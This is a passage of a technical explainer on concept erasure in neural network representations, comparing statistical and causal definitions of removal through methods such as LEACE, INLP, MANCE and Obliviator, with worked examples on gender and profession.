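# Causal and counterfactual definitions of removing a concept from representations

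## What concept erasure does and why correlated features make "removed" ambiguous

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for editing a neural network's internal representations to remove a chosen concept, such as a person's gender, while keeping everything else. A neural network turns the words or pixels of an input into a list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into a new one until the last layer produces an output. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Erasure changes those numbers but not the network's trained weights.

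Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, name two purposes for concept erasure, fairness and interpretability. A firm that screens job applications may want a classifier that cannot use an applicant's gender. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model relies on gender can erase that concept and check whether the model's output changes. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) traces the linear version of the idea to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 looked for the directions along which word vectors differed by gender. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, erased gender, sycophancy and other concepts from the representations of 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters.

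Both purposes depend on what "no longer there" means. In biographies, gender is correlated with profession, hobbies, and the clubs people joined, so if an eraser takes out gender but leaves profession, gender can often still be guessed from what remains. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as a failure.

### Representations, concepts and probes

A representation is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a point in a space with one dimension per number. The representations in Avitan and colleagues' experiments have between 768 and 5,376 dimensions. A concept is a labeled attribute of the inputs. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) define a concept by the finite set of values it can take. For instance, the grammatical number of an English verb can be singular, plural or not applicable.

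*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) explains erasure with an example about laptops. Each laptop has a vector and a colour, and the task is to find a function that changes the vectors so that they no longer predict the colour but still predict other properties of interest. Saillenfest (2026) points out in *MUtE* that a function that maps every input to the same point satisfies the first requirement perfectly. The second requirement is necessary because such a function also removes all other information about the laptops.

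Nobody can read a concept off several thousand numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, a second and usually small classifier that guesses the concept from the representation. To test an erasure, Avitan and colleagues train a new probe on the edited representations and measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen. The leakage is this accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. They also train probes for a control concept that the erasure should have left intact (profession, when the target is gender) and measure how much the edit lowers their accuracy. An edit that leaves control concepts unharmed is selective, or what they call "surgical".

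A probe can show that a concept is recoverable from a representation, but not that the network uses it. For image classifiers, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes whether an attribute is recoverable from the edited representation from whether a visual cue still affects the classifier's decision.

Erasure is easiest to picture in two dimensions. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language model about to continue the words "The kids". The vertical coordinate of its representation encodes grammatical number, and the horizontal one encodes which verb is coming, *walk* or *go*. Setting the vertical coordinate to zero everywhere removes number but keeps the verb, because the points for *walk* and *walks* now coincide while those for *walk* and *go* remain separate.

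The direction to remove need not be one of the axes. If u is a vector of length one that points along it, erasure replaces each representation h by

h′ = h − (h · u) u,

where h · u measures how far h extends in the direction u. Take h = (3, 2). With u = (1, 0) the result is (0, 2), and only the first coordinate has changed. With the slanted direction u = (0.6, 0.8) the overlap is 3.4 and the result is (0.96, −0.72), so both coordinates have moved. An eraser that misjudges the direction therefore damages whatever lies next to the concept.

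### One hundred biographies

The following example is constructed. It borrows its two coordinates from an illustration in Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, and the head-count is invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A model has read 100 short biographies:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 10 | 50 |
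| Men | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Suppose a representation encodes each person as two numbers. The gender coordinate is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the profession coordinate is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. A woman surgeon is then (1, −1) and a man surgeon is (−1, −1). Setting the gender coordinate to zero moves both to (0, −1).

(Zero is an odd value here, since none of the 100 people had it. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses erasure only on a disease-detection dataset, where zero can mean that a patient lacks a symptom. For gender and occupation, which have no such "absent" state, it calls erasure ill-defined.)

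Someone who sees only the edited vectors can still guess gender by saying "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon. This is right for 40 women and 40 men, or 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. One could say that gender has been removed, because the coordinate that held it is gone and what remains is a person's profession, which a model that sorts biographies by profession needs. But one could also say that it hasn't, because anyone who wants to treat the women differently can still identify most of them.

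Information theory offers a measure of what is left that does not depend on a particular guesser. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For gender G and profession P,

I(G; P) = Σ p(g, p) · log₂ [ p(g, p) / ( p(g) p(p) ) ],

where the sum runs over the four cells of the table. Each cell would hold a quarter of the biographies if gender and profession had nothing to do with each other. In fact two cells hold 0.4 and two hold 0.1, so the sum is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. Before the deletion the representation carried the full bit about gender. Deletion removed 0.72 of it.

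Belrose and colleagues reason that a model cannot use a concept unless its outputs, and hence its hidden states, share information with that concept, so reducing the shared information to zero prevents the model from using it. But this can require erasing other features too. In a toy case from Guerner and colleagues, the verb *walk* occurs only in the plural and *go* only in the singular. The verb alone therefore carries 0.88 bits about number, which is all the uncertainty there was, and reaching zero would require erasing the verb as well. Guerner and colleagues conclude that zero information, measured this way, is the wrong criterion for success.

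Real biographies reveal more about gender than the constructed ones. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. In the test set, 14.6% of the surgeons are women. They deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then drew a sample with equally many men and women in every occupation, so that occupation could not predict gender. Their classifiers still identified gender correctly in 65.5% to 68.2% of cases, against 50% for guessing, and one classifier's most heavily weighted words included "husband" and "mother". In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) report that RoBERTa, a stronger language model, exceeded 90% after a similar deletion.

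Occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy in these data, according to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024). This sets a floor, because a representation that predicts gender less accurately than that cannot support perfect classification of occupation. The floor is 80% for the 100 constructed biographies. The same problem arises with images. In the celebrity photographs that Avitan and colleagues used, the label "male" has an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the label for wearing lipstick, and heavy make-up and the absence of a beard are also among its closest correlates. It is not obvious whether erasing "male" should also remove information about lipstick.

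### Seeing, doing and imagining

For many researchers, whether the leftover 0.28 bits are "gender" depends on what caused them, and counting biographies does not show the cause. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels.

Seeing is the lowest level. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its receipts. We write P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where we observe x. In the example, 80% of the nurses are women, so P(woman | nurse) = 0.8. Probes belong to this level because *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places all supervised learning there.

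The next kind of question is about intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x this way. Suppose a shop wants to know what would happen to sales if it doubled the price. Old receipts from expensive weeks are a poor guide, because whatever made the price high in those weeks may also have affected sales. In the nurse example, the question is what share of people would be nurses if someone could set everyone's gender to "man".

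Imagining concerns a single case whose outcome is already known. For instance, if Joe spent two years in college and earns a certain salary, we can ask what he would earn had he finished. This is a counterfactual, written P(y_x | x′, y′), which is the probability of y had x held, given that x′ and y′ in fact did. In the example of gender and profession, we ask what profession a woman who is a nurse would have had if she had been a man.

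In Pearl's hierarchy of seeing, doing and counterfactuals, a model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher levels. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites the formal version, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that two causal models that agree at a lower level generally do not agree at a higher one.

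Two populations can respond identically to an intervention but differ in their counterfactuals. Suppose that in an invented population A, 60% of people would be nurses as women and surgeons as men, 20% would be nurses either way, and 20% would be surgeons either way. In population B, 80% would be nurses as women and surgeons as men, and the other 20% would be the opposite. If everyone's gender were set to "woman", both populations would contain 80% nurses, and if it were set to "man", both would contain 20%. No experiment that assigns genders and counts professions can therefore tell A from B. But the chance that a woman who is a nurse would have been a surgeon as a man is 60 in 80, or 75%, in population A and 100% in population B.

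### Three graphs behind one table

A causal graph describes where a correlation comes from. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second for at least one individual. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption, because it means there is no direct effect for anyone. The graph must also include any common cause of two variables on it, even if nobody measured that cause.

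According to a rule of thumb known as Reichenbach's principle, when two things correlate, one causes the other or they share a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* warns that this does not hold universally, and Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, discusses the most familiar exception, selection. If we rule out occupation causing gender, three graphs could produce the table of nurses and surgeons.

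In one possible causal structure, gender influences profession because families, schools and employers steer women towards nursing and men towards surgery. As a result, 80% of the women and 20% of the men become nurses. If profession in turn affects what the biography says, it is a mediator, meaning that gender affects the text through profession. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the example of admissions at Berkeley, where on one plausible causal graph gender influences the choice of department and the department influences who gets in.

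*Gender ← template → profession.* Suppose a company made up the biographies as test data. For each one, it picked one of two templates by coin toss, and the template set the odds for gender and, separately, for profession. If one template yields 89% women and 89% nurses, and the other 89% men and 89% surgeons, the result matches the table above to within rounding. Gender doesn't influence profession here, and the two are unrelated within either template. Such a common cause is hard to imagine for a real person's gender but ordinary in text. Guerner and colleagues, for example, trace the correlation in their verb example to the preceding words, which determine both the part of the representation that encodes number and the part that encodes the verb.

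In the structure *gender → inclusion ← profession*, both variables affect who is included in the data. Suppose gender and profession are independent among 200 people, with 50 in each cell. A website prints the biographies of 40 of the 50 women nurses and 40 of the 50 men surgeons, but of only 10 women surgeons and 10 men nurses. Anyone who collects data from the website gets the counts in the table. Price illustrates selection with Second World War bombers, which returned from missions with hardly any bullet holes in certain places because aircraft hit there did not come back. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) distinguishes selection, where the analyst looks only at cases with a certain common effect, from the template case, where two variables have a common cause. Real web biographies are also selected. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept only those that opened with a name followed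 by "is a" and one of their 28 job titles, and they note that the people in them differ demographically from the workforce.

A probe scores 80% on all three datasets, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits in each. The answers differ only when we intervene. If we set everyone's gender to "man", the share of nurses falls to 20% in the dataset where gender influences profession. It stays at 50% where the templates or the website produced the correlation, because profession does not respond to gender in those cases. So the same profession coordinate carries an effect of gender in the first dataset and is only correlated with gender in the other two. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that one can sometimes translate a counterfactual requirement into a test on observed data, but that the right test depends on the true causal structure.

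The graph also determines what a comparison between genders should hold fixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the biographies they studied and swapped "he" and "she", which changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations, depending on the model. They note that this measures how the classifier would treat the same text with the other gender's words in it, not how it would treat the same person had that person been of the other gender. Measuring the second would also require changing everything else in the biography that goes with gender.

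### Four answers

Researchers have defined when a concept has been removed in four ways. The statistical definition requires only observed data, while the other three rely on assumptions about what causes what.

1. Nothing predicts the concept: on the edited representation no predictor, or none of a stated class such as the linear ones, does better than a constant guess, a property that Belrose and colleagues call guardedness.
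2. No concept-causal feature remains: Kumar and colleagues want to remove every feature of the representation that changes when the concept is changed in the input, and to leave its mere correlates intact.
3. Counterfactual pairs get the same representation: two inputs that differ in the concept, and in whatever the chosen causal graph makes depend on it, must end up at the same point.
4. Only forbidden causal paths are cut: the influence of gender must vanish along the routes that someone has judged illegitimate, and may stay along others, such as a person's choice of profession.

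## The statistical view: any remaining predictability counts

On the statistical view, an eraser has removed a concept only when nobody can predict the concept from what is left. The reason a prediction succeeds does not matter. If profession predicts gender, then a representation that still encodes profession also encodes gender. The weak form of the definition considers only linear predictors, while the strong form considers every possible predictor.

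### Linear guardedness and full independence

Write X for the original representation, R for the edited one and C for the concept. A linear predictor gives each number in R a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. For Belrose and colleagues, R linearly guards C if no such predictor does better than one that ignores R and always gives the same answer:

min over W and b of E[ L(b + WR, C) ] = min over b of E[ L(b, C) ]

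W holds the weights, b is the constant, E is an average over the data, and L is a loss, a penalty for bad predictions. The equation must hold for every convex loss, meaning one whose curve never bends downwards. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

Belrose and colleagues prove that the equation holds exactly when R has the same average for every value of the concept, or equivalently, when every coordinate of R has zero covariance with C. Equal averages are enough because, with a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing every woman's vector with the average woman's and every man's with the average man's never raises the loss (Jensen's inequality). If the two averages are equal, everyone then has the same vector, so the predictor has to give everyone the same answer. If the averages differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to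 a constant predictor lowers its cross-entropy.

Full independence requires the whole distribution of R, not just its average, to be the same for every value of the concept. The mutual information I(R; C) is then zero, and no predictor of any kind does better than a constant guess. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) calls this perfect concept erasure.

### From INLP to Obliviator

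INLP (iterative nullspace projection), a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this with new classifiers. LEACE works without repetition by rescaling the data so that all directions have equal variance, deleting the direction that correlates with the concept, and undoing the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues prove that among all such linear edits that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance.

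The 100 constructed biographies show what this does. Let g be a person's gender coordinate and p the profession coordinate, each +1 or −1 as before. Their covariance is 0.6. LEACE turns (g, p) into (0, p − 0.6g), so one informative number remains:

| | Number of people | Value after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 40 | 0.4 |
| Women surgeons | 10 | −1.6 |
| Men nurses | 10 | 1.6 |
| Men surgeons | 40 | −0.4 |

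The average is zero for both women and men, so a linear probe trained in the usual way, with a convex loss, does no better than a constant guess. But all nurses have positive values and all surgeons negative ones, and the rule "positive means woman" is right for 80 of the 100 people. The theorem allows this because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy only counts mistakes, while a convex loss also depends on how far the 20 exceptions lie from zero, and here they exactly offset the other 80. A predictor that can treat the four values separately identifies everyone's gender. LEACE therefore leaves the full bit of information about gender, whereas deleting the gender coordinate left 0.28 bits.

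Real representations are noisier than this, but the gap between linear and nonlinear probes is large there too. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the *Bias in Bios* biographies as represented by BERT, an early language model. A linear probe for gender then did no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the 28 professions dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%. INLP did not reach chance with a comparably small edit. The profession classifier had been more likely to recognize, say, a surgeon of one gender than of the other, and LEACE reduced the typical size of that gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Avitan and colleagues tried LEACE on 13 newer language models, a small neural network still identified gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% from always guessing the more common gender.

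Newer methods therefore aim at full independence. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) say in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that kernel methods, which map the representation into a richer space and erase linearly there, stop only the predictors that are linear in that space. Their method, Obliviator, uses a measure of dependence called HSIC, which adds up the squared strengths of the correlations between smooth functions of R and functions of C. With a suitable family of functions, the total is zero only if R and C are independent. Obliviator trains a series of small networks, each of which lowers this total for the concept while keeping it high for the information that should stay.

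In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) keep the edit itself linear. They search for a projection that makes the distributions for women and men similar, using a distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. LEACE makes only their averages equal.

### Why a correlate should count

Defenders of the statistical view think first about who will use the representation. Akbari and colleagues describe the goal of erasure as "protection against all adversaries". An employer who wants to reject women can use a women's chess club on the CV as easily as a gender coordinate, with the same result for the applicant. This can also happen without bad intentions, because a classifier trained on past decisions that disfavoured women will use any feature that helps it reproduce those decisions.

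The argument is strongest when whoever erases the concept cannot know how the representation will be used. Chowdhury and colleagues consider a company that shares representations with its customers and wants to keep the gender or race of the people behind the data private. The company cannot inspect every customer's model, but it does not need to if the representation contains no information about gender, because no later computation can recover that information.

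The definition also doesn't require a causal graph. The table of nurses and surgeons leaks 0.28 bits under all three graphs, so two auditors who disagree about how gender affects careers can still agree on this number. Under a causal definition, they would first have to resolve their disagreement, and the data they have is usually not enough to do that.

Finally, a claim of full erasure is easy to refute. A single probe that reliably beats guessing on new examples is enough, and anyone can train one. (Kumar, Tan and Sharma see a defect here, since such a probe may succeed through a mere correlate. On the statistical view that is a leak like any other.)

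A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better probe might have succeeded. A failure can even be no evidence at all. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE must score at chance by construction.

### The price of zero leakage

Suppose we want to erase C but keep some other label Y, such as profession. If Y stays recoverable, there is a function g that computes it from the edited representation, so g(R) = Y. The data-processing inequality says that computing something from R cannot create information about C that R did not have. Therefore

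I(C; R) ≥ I(C; g(R)) = I(C; Y).

If Y and C are correlated, the right-hand side is above zero, so any representation from which Y can be fully recovered has nonzero leakage. For the nurses and surgeons, the leakage is at least 0.28 bits, no matter which eraser is used.

Nobody recovers professions perfectly in practice, but zero leakage also limits how accurate the guesses can be. If an eraser leaves gender at chance on the 100 biographies, the best possible accuracy for guessing professions from the result is 70%. To see why, consider a rule that guesses "woman" whenever the profession guess is "nurse" and "man" otherwise. With correct professions, this rule would get 80 genders right, and each wrong profession can lower that count by at most one. Since gender is at chance, the rule can get only 50 right on average, so at least 30 of the profession guesses must be wrong on average.

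The same reasoning gives a milder limit for real biographies. In *Bias in Bios*, occupation predicts gender with 62% accuracy, while always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time. Because of this 8-point difference, occupation accuracy can be at most about 92% with zero leakage. Belrose and colleagues' classifiers were well below that before any erasure.

Chowdhury and colleagues ask how much information of any kind can survive perfect erasure. Their answer is

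I(R; X) ≤ H(X | C),

where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once we know the concept. Each constructed biography carries 1.72 bits, of which one is gender, so at most 0.72 can survive. They also describe a "perfect erasure function" that reaches the limit when the groups have the same distribution up to relabelling. The biographies meet this condition, since 80% of the women are at one point and 20% at another, and the same is true of the men.

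The function matches points of equal probability. It sends the 40 women nurses and the 40 men surgeons to one new point, and the 10 women surgeons and 10 men nurses to another. Each new point is half women and half men, so gender can't be predicted from it, and all 0.72 bits survive. But each new point is also half nurses and half surgeons, so profession can't be predicted either. The remaining information is whether a person's profession is the usual one for their gender. Chowdhury and colleagues measure usefulness as information about the original representation because they want an eraser that suits any later task. An eraser can maximize this measure and still remove the label that a particular task needs.

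(When the groups' distributions differ by more than relabelling, the function has to send some points to random destinations. Erasure is then still perfect, but the limit is out of reach. The method also needs to know the distributions, which are hard to estimate from a limited sample of long vectors.)

If some leakage is acceptable, a representation can keep more information, but one that keeps u bits must leak at least u − H(X | C) bits. For instance, keeping one bit means leaking at least 0.28 bits. Deleting the gender coordinate keeps one bit, the profession, and leaks exactly 0.28 bits, so no other eraser can keep as much and leak less.

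The matching example also reveals a gap in the definition. Women nurses and men nurses are at different points in the edited representation, so someone who knows from another source that a person is a nurse can read the person's gender off the representation with certainty. The representation can therefore carry no information about gender overall but full information within each profession. A model can even use gender in this situation, since changing a woman nurse into a man nurse changes R. This is an exception to Belrose and colleagues' argument that a model cannot use a concept without sharing information with it. It occurs when a model combines the concept with a correlate in such a way that the overall association cancels.

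He and colleagues study this gap in medical images. A hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, but it does not want to reveal which patients had a chest tube, a sign of earlier invasive treatment. The diagnosis itself reveals some of this information, and anyone allowed to know the diagnosis is allowed to make that inference. He and colleagues call this imputation, and they use conditional leakage for what the representation reveals beyond the diagnosis.

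They prove that linear guardedness over the whole population and linear guardedness within each diagnosis cannot both hold if the diagnosis correlates with the secret and the vectors keep any linear signal about the diagnosis. In the example of the nurses and surgeons, if women and men within each profession have the same average vector, n for nurses and s for surgeons, then the overall average is 0.8n + 0.2s for women and 0.2n + 0.8s for men. The difference, 0.6(n − s), is zero only if n = s, in which case the averages no longer distinguish the professions.

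He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and conditional leakage persisted in every model. On the chest X-rays, an attack that saw only the erased representations did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. A common type of audit would have passed them. Yet chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE equalizes the averages within each diagnosis and accepts whatever the diagnosis itself reveals. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had cost, with about as much conditional leakage as LEACE. (SPLINCE, another variant, keeps linear guardedness over the whole population but preserves the covariance with a chosen label.)

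### Forty face attributes and their correlates

Avitan and colleagues ran the largest test of how correlation affects erasure. Their method, MANCE, trains a small neural network to predict the concept and finds the direction to move each representation to make the prediction less certain. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby unedited representations also vary. The idea is that natural representations fill only a thin, curved region of the space, and that an edit that stays in this region does less damage to other concepts. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight. A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then deletes two directions along which the spread of the data differs most between the concept's values.

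They tested it in 119 settings. Thirty-nine pair each of the 13 language models with each of three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety). The other 80 use celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, each of which was the target twice, once with its five most correlated attributes as control concepts and once with its five least correlated. The researchers limited how many points of accuracy the controls could lose on average, and reported the edit with the least leakage within that limit. In each cell below, the first number is how many of the 40 attributes had any edit within the limit, and the second is the average leakage on those attributes, in percentage points.

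| Controls and permitted loss | MANCE++ | Obliviator | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least correlated, 1 point | 39; 0.7 | 15; 0.0 | 39; 6.6 |
| Least correlated, 3 points | 40; 0.0 | 29; 0.0 | 40; 6.4 |
| Most correlated, 1 point | 19; 0.5 | 2; 0.0 | 20; 3.9 |
| Most correlated, 3 points | 34; 2.6 | 15; 0.0 | 37; 6.2 |

The leakage figures are averages over different sets of attributes, so we can learn little from Obliviator's perfect score on two attributes. The coverage figures are more informative. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ covered 39 attributes when the controls had little to do with the target, but only 19 when they were close correlates. Coverage also dropped for LEACE and Obliviator. The data-processing bound predicts such a drop, but it does not determine how much of it a better method could have avoided.

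The bound is severe for some attributes. For example, "male" and wearing lipstick have an absolute correlation of about 0.8. If both labels were evenly split, lipstick would predict "male" with 90% accuracy, and zero leakage about "male" would cap lipstick accuracy at 60%. A lipstick probe that began at 90% would lose 30 points, which alone would add six points to the average loss over five controls. If a method appeared to erase "male" completely while staying within the three-point limit, its probe probably missed some remaining information about "male".

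### Chance-level gender with profession nearly intact

The result for gender in text seems at first to violate the bound. With a permitted loss of five points, MANCE++ lowered the average accuracy of the gender probe to 53.9%, exactly the share of the more common gender. Profession accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average. On this criterion, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did not reach it on any.

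This does not violate the bound, because the profession probes make mistakes. The bound requires about 8 wrong occupations in every 100, and if these probes resemble the ones Belrose and colleagues trained, they make more than twice as many. But for gender to be gone, the errors must leave the probe assigning women and men to surgery, nursing and every other occupation at equal rates, and nothing makes ordinary errors do that. A simple check would be to guess gender from the profession probe's answers. If the guesses were right more than 53.9% of the time, the representation would still contain information about gender, whatever the gender probe found.

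There is also direct evidence that the gender probe misses some information. On Gemma-3-12B, it scored exactly at chance after LEACE. The researchers then deleted two more directions from the same representations, and a new probe of the same kind scored 60.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the information must have been there when the first probe scored at chance. The probe is a small network with 128 hidden units, trained for at most 200 steps. For methods that work in rounds, the researchers also picked the round with the lowest measured leakage, which favours rounds in which the probe did badly by chance. Avitan and colleagues say that their figures are measurements under a fixed probing procedure and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

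Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) provide a second case in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They took a language model's representations of toxic and harmless prompts and applied MiMiC, an existing method that shifts and rescales representations to make them look non-toxic. New probes then detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. After they reversed the edit, new probes reached 84.9%. A reversible edit removes no information, so the lower score reflected only what the probes had failed to learn.

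Both cases suggest that a chance-level score shows only that the particular probe found nothing. Current evidence suggests that MANCE++ removes much more gender information than LEACE does, but how much remains is unknown.

Simai and colleagues' own eraser gives clearer evidence about correlates. Its encoder compresses the representation, and its decoder reconstructs the original from the compressed version and the concept label. Since the decoder is given the label, the encoder doesn't need to preserve it, and a penalty based on HSIC reduces how much of it remains. On BERT's representations of the biographies, a gender probe scored about 56% and profession accuracy was about 74%. At a similar gender score, Obliviator's profession accuracy was at most 61%. These gender probes were larger than Avitan and colleagues', and each score is the best of three training runs, so a weak probe is a less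 likely explanation for the result.

The method's guarantee assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false for gender and profession. Simai and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which they could control the correlation. Each data point had three hidden numbers, and they increased the concept's dependence on the first in steps, from none to complete. A probe for the concept stayed near chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became harder to recover as the correlation grew, as expected of an eraser that obeys the bound.

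The toxicity experiment by Simai and colleagues shows the same conflict in real text. The topic of a prompt alone predicts whether it is toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They take this as a limit on how far any method can erase toxicity without destroying content, but the limit applies only if the topic stays fully recoverable. Their own eraser left toxicity detectable at 77.1%, down from 86.8%.

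## The causal-feature view: only what the concept itself causes counts

The statistical view requires an eraser to remove correlates of the concept, such as profession for gender or a prompt's topic for toxicity, to the extent that they predict it. Kumar and colleagues want an eraser to leave these correlates alone. Their case is clearest for a classifier that sorts biographies by profession. If it gives the same answer for a nurse of either gender, it does not use gender, even though most of the people it labels as nurses are women. An eraser that damages the profession feature makes this classifier less accurate without making it fairer.

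### Concept-causal features

Each coordinate of a representation is a feature. Kumar and colleagues call a feature concept-causal if changing the concept, and changing the input accordingly, changes the feature's value. Write x_c for the text as it would read if the concept had the value c, and h_j(x) for feature j of the representation of x. Feature j is concept-causal if

h_j(x_c) ≠ h_j(x_c′).

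An eraser succeeds if it removes every concept-causal feature from the representation and leaves the other features intact. Kumar and colleagues assume that all the other features serve the main task, the one the model was built for. They can tolerate some remaining concept-causal features, but their "key criterion" is that the task features correlated with the concept survive. Defenders of the statistical view care more about removing the concept than about keeping those task features.

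The two views can rank the same edits in opposite order. Suppose templates produced the correlation in the 100 biographies, so that profession does not depend on gender. Deleting the gender coordinate then succeeds completely on the causal view, although a probe still identifies gender 80% of the time. LEACE leaves linear probes at chance but fails on the causal view, because it places a woman surgeon at −1.6 but would place her at −0.4 if she were a man.

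### Why the best probe is slanted

INLP deletes the direction that a trained probe finds. A probe will use a correlate of the concept if doing so improves its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can use a correlate even when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy (Lemma 3.1).

They assume that the representation has two separate blocks, z_p for the concept-causal features and z_m for the task features, and that z_p alone separates the concept's two values perfectly. Label these values y = +1 and y = −1. A linear probe with weights w places example i at a distance of

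y_i (w · z_i) / ‖w‖

from its decision boundary, and the smallest of these distances is the probe's margin. The max-margin probe is the one whose margin is largest. It matters because, when the classes are separable, a classifier trained with the usual logistic loss approaches it if training goes on long enough.

The proof starts with the best probe that uses only z_p, scaled so that the examples closest to the boundary score exactly 1. Now tilt this probe by a small angle θ towards the task features without changing its length. An example's new score is

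y [ cos θ (w_p · z_p) + ‖w_p‖ sin θ (e · z_m) ],

where e is a direction among the task features. For the closest examples, the first term drops from 1 to cos θ, a loss of about θ²/2. The second term adds an amount proportional to θ, provided that the task features point to the correct concept value for these examples. When θ is small, θ² is much smaller than θ, so their scores rise above 1. All other examples already scored more than 1, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. Every score is now above 1, which means that the tilted probe has a larger margin than the clean one.

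The condition on the task features concerns only the examples closest to the boundary, so the probe can use a correlate that does not predict the concept well in the data as a whole. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary when the concept has only one coordinate. The original 100 biographies do not meet it because everyone there is equally close to the boundary, including the women surgeons and men nurses, whose professions would predict the wrong gender. The max-margin probe for that table therefore uses gender alone.

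### How INLP makes a fair classifier unfair

A small change to the table is enough to slant the probe. Suppose the gender coordinate measures how strongly a text marks the person's gender, and that biographies of women surgeons and men nurses mark it more strongly ("the first woman to head the department"). One woman nurse's biography also emphasizes her gender.

| | Gender | Profession | Profession after INLP |
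|---|---|---|---|
| 39 women nurses | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 woman nurse | 3 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 10 women surgeons | 2 | −1 | −1.6 |
| 10 men nurses | −2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 40 men surgeons | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

A probe that uses only gender has a margin of 1. Tilting it by 10 degrees subtracts 0.015 from the closest people's distance to the boundary and adds 0.174. The margin keeps growing until the tilt is about 27 degrees, where it reaches 1.34 and the women surgeons and men nurses have become equally close. The direction with the largest margin is therefore (0.894, 0.447).

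When INLP deletes this direction, the profession coordinate p becomes 0.8p − 0.4g. Suppose a classifier labels people as nurses if their profession coordinate is positive. It was fair before the edit because it did not use gender. INLP does not change the classifier, but its input now depends on gender. The profession coordinate of the woman whose biography dwells on her gender drops from 1 to −0.4, so the classifier labels her a surgeon. A male nurse whose biography marked his gender just as strongly would have a coordinate of 2.0 and keep the correct label.

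Theorem 3.2 extends this to any number of features. If the probe gives weight to both blocks, the first round of INLP mixes them, and no later round can separate them because a projection cannot be reversed. In the unlikely case that the probe uses only task features, INLP damages those and leaves the concept unchanged. Further rounds shorten the vectors and can reduce them to zero. In the example, a second round would remove the only direction left.

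Theorem 3.3 concerns adversarial removal, which trains a model and a probe together, with the model trained to make the probe inaccurate. The tilting argument applies again with the roles exchanged, because a main-task classifier can gain margin by also using the concept. So if one encoder has correctly removed the concept, another exists that still uses it, has a larger main-task margin and gives the adversarial probe the same accuracy. Under further assumptions about the examples closest to the boundary, this second encoder also does better on the combined training objective, so training moves away from the correct solution.

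### What INLP did to clean classifiers

The theorems assume neatly separated features that stay fixed, and max-margin training. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments without these assumptions, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length, varied by adding the word "pad" ten times |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence |
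| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from words and location |

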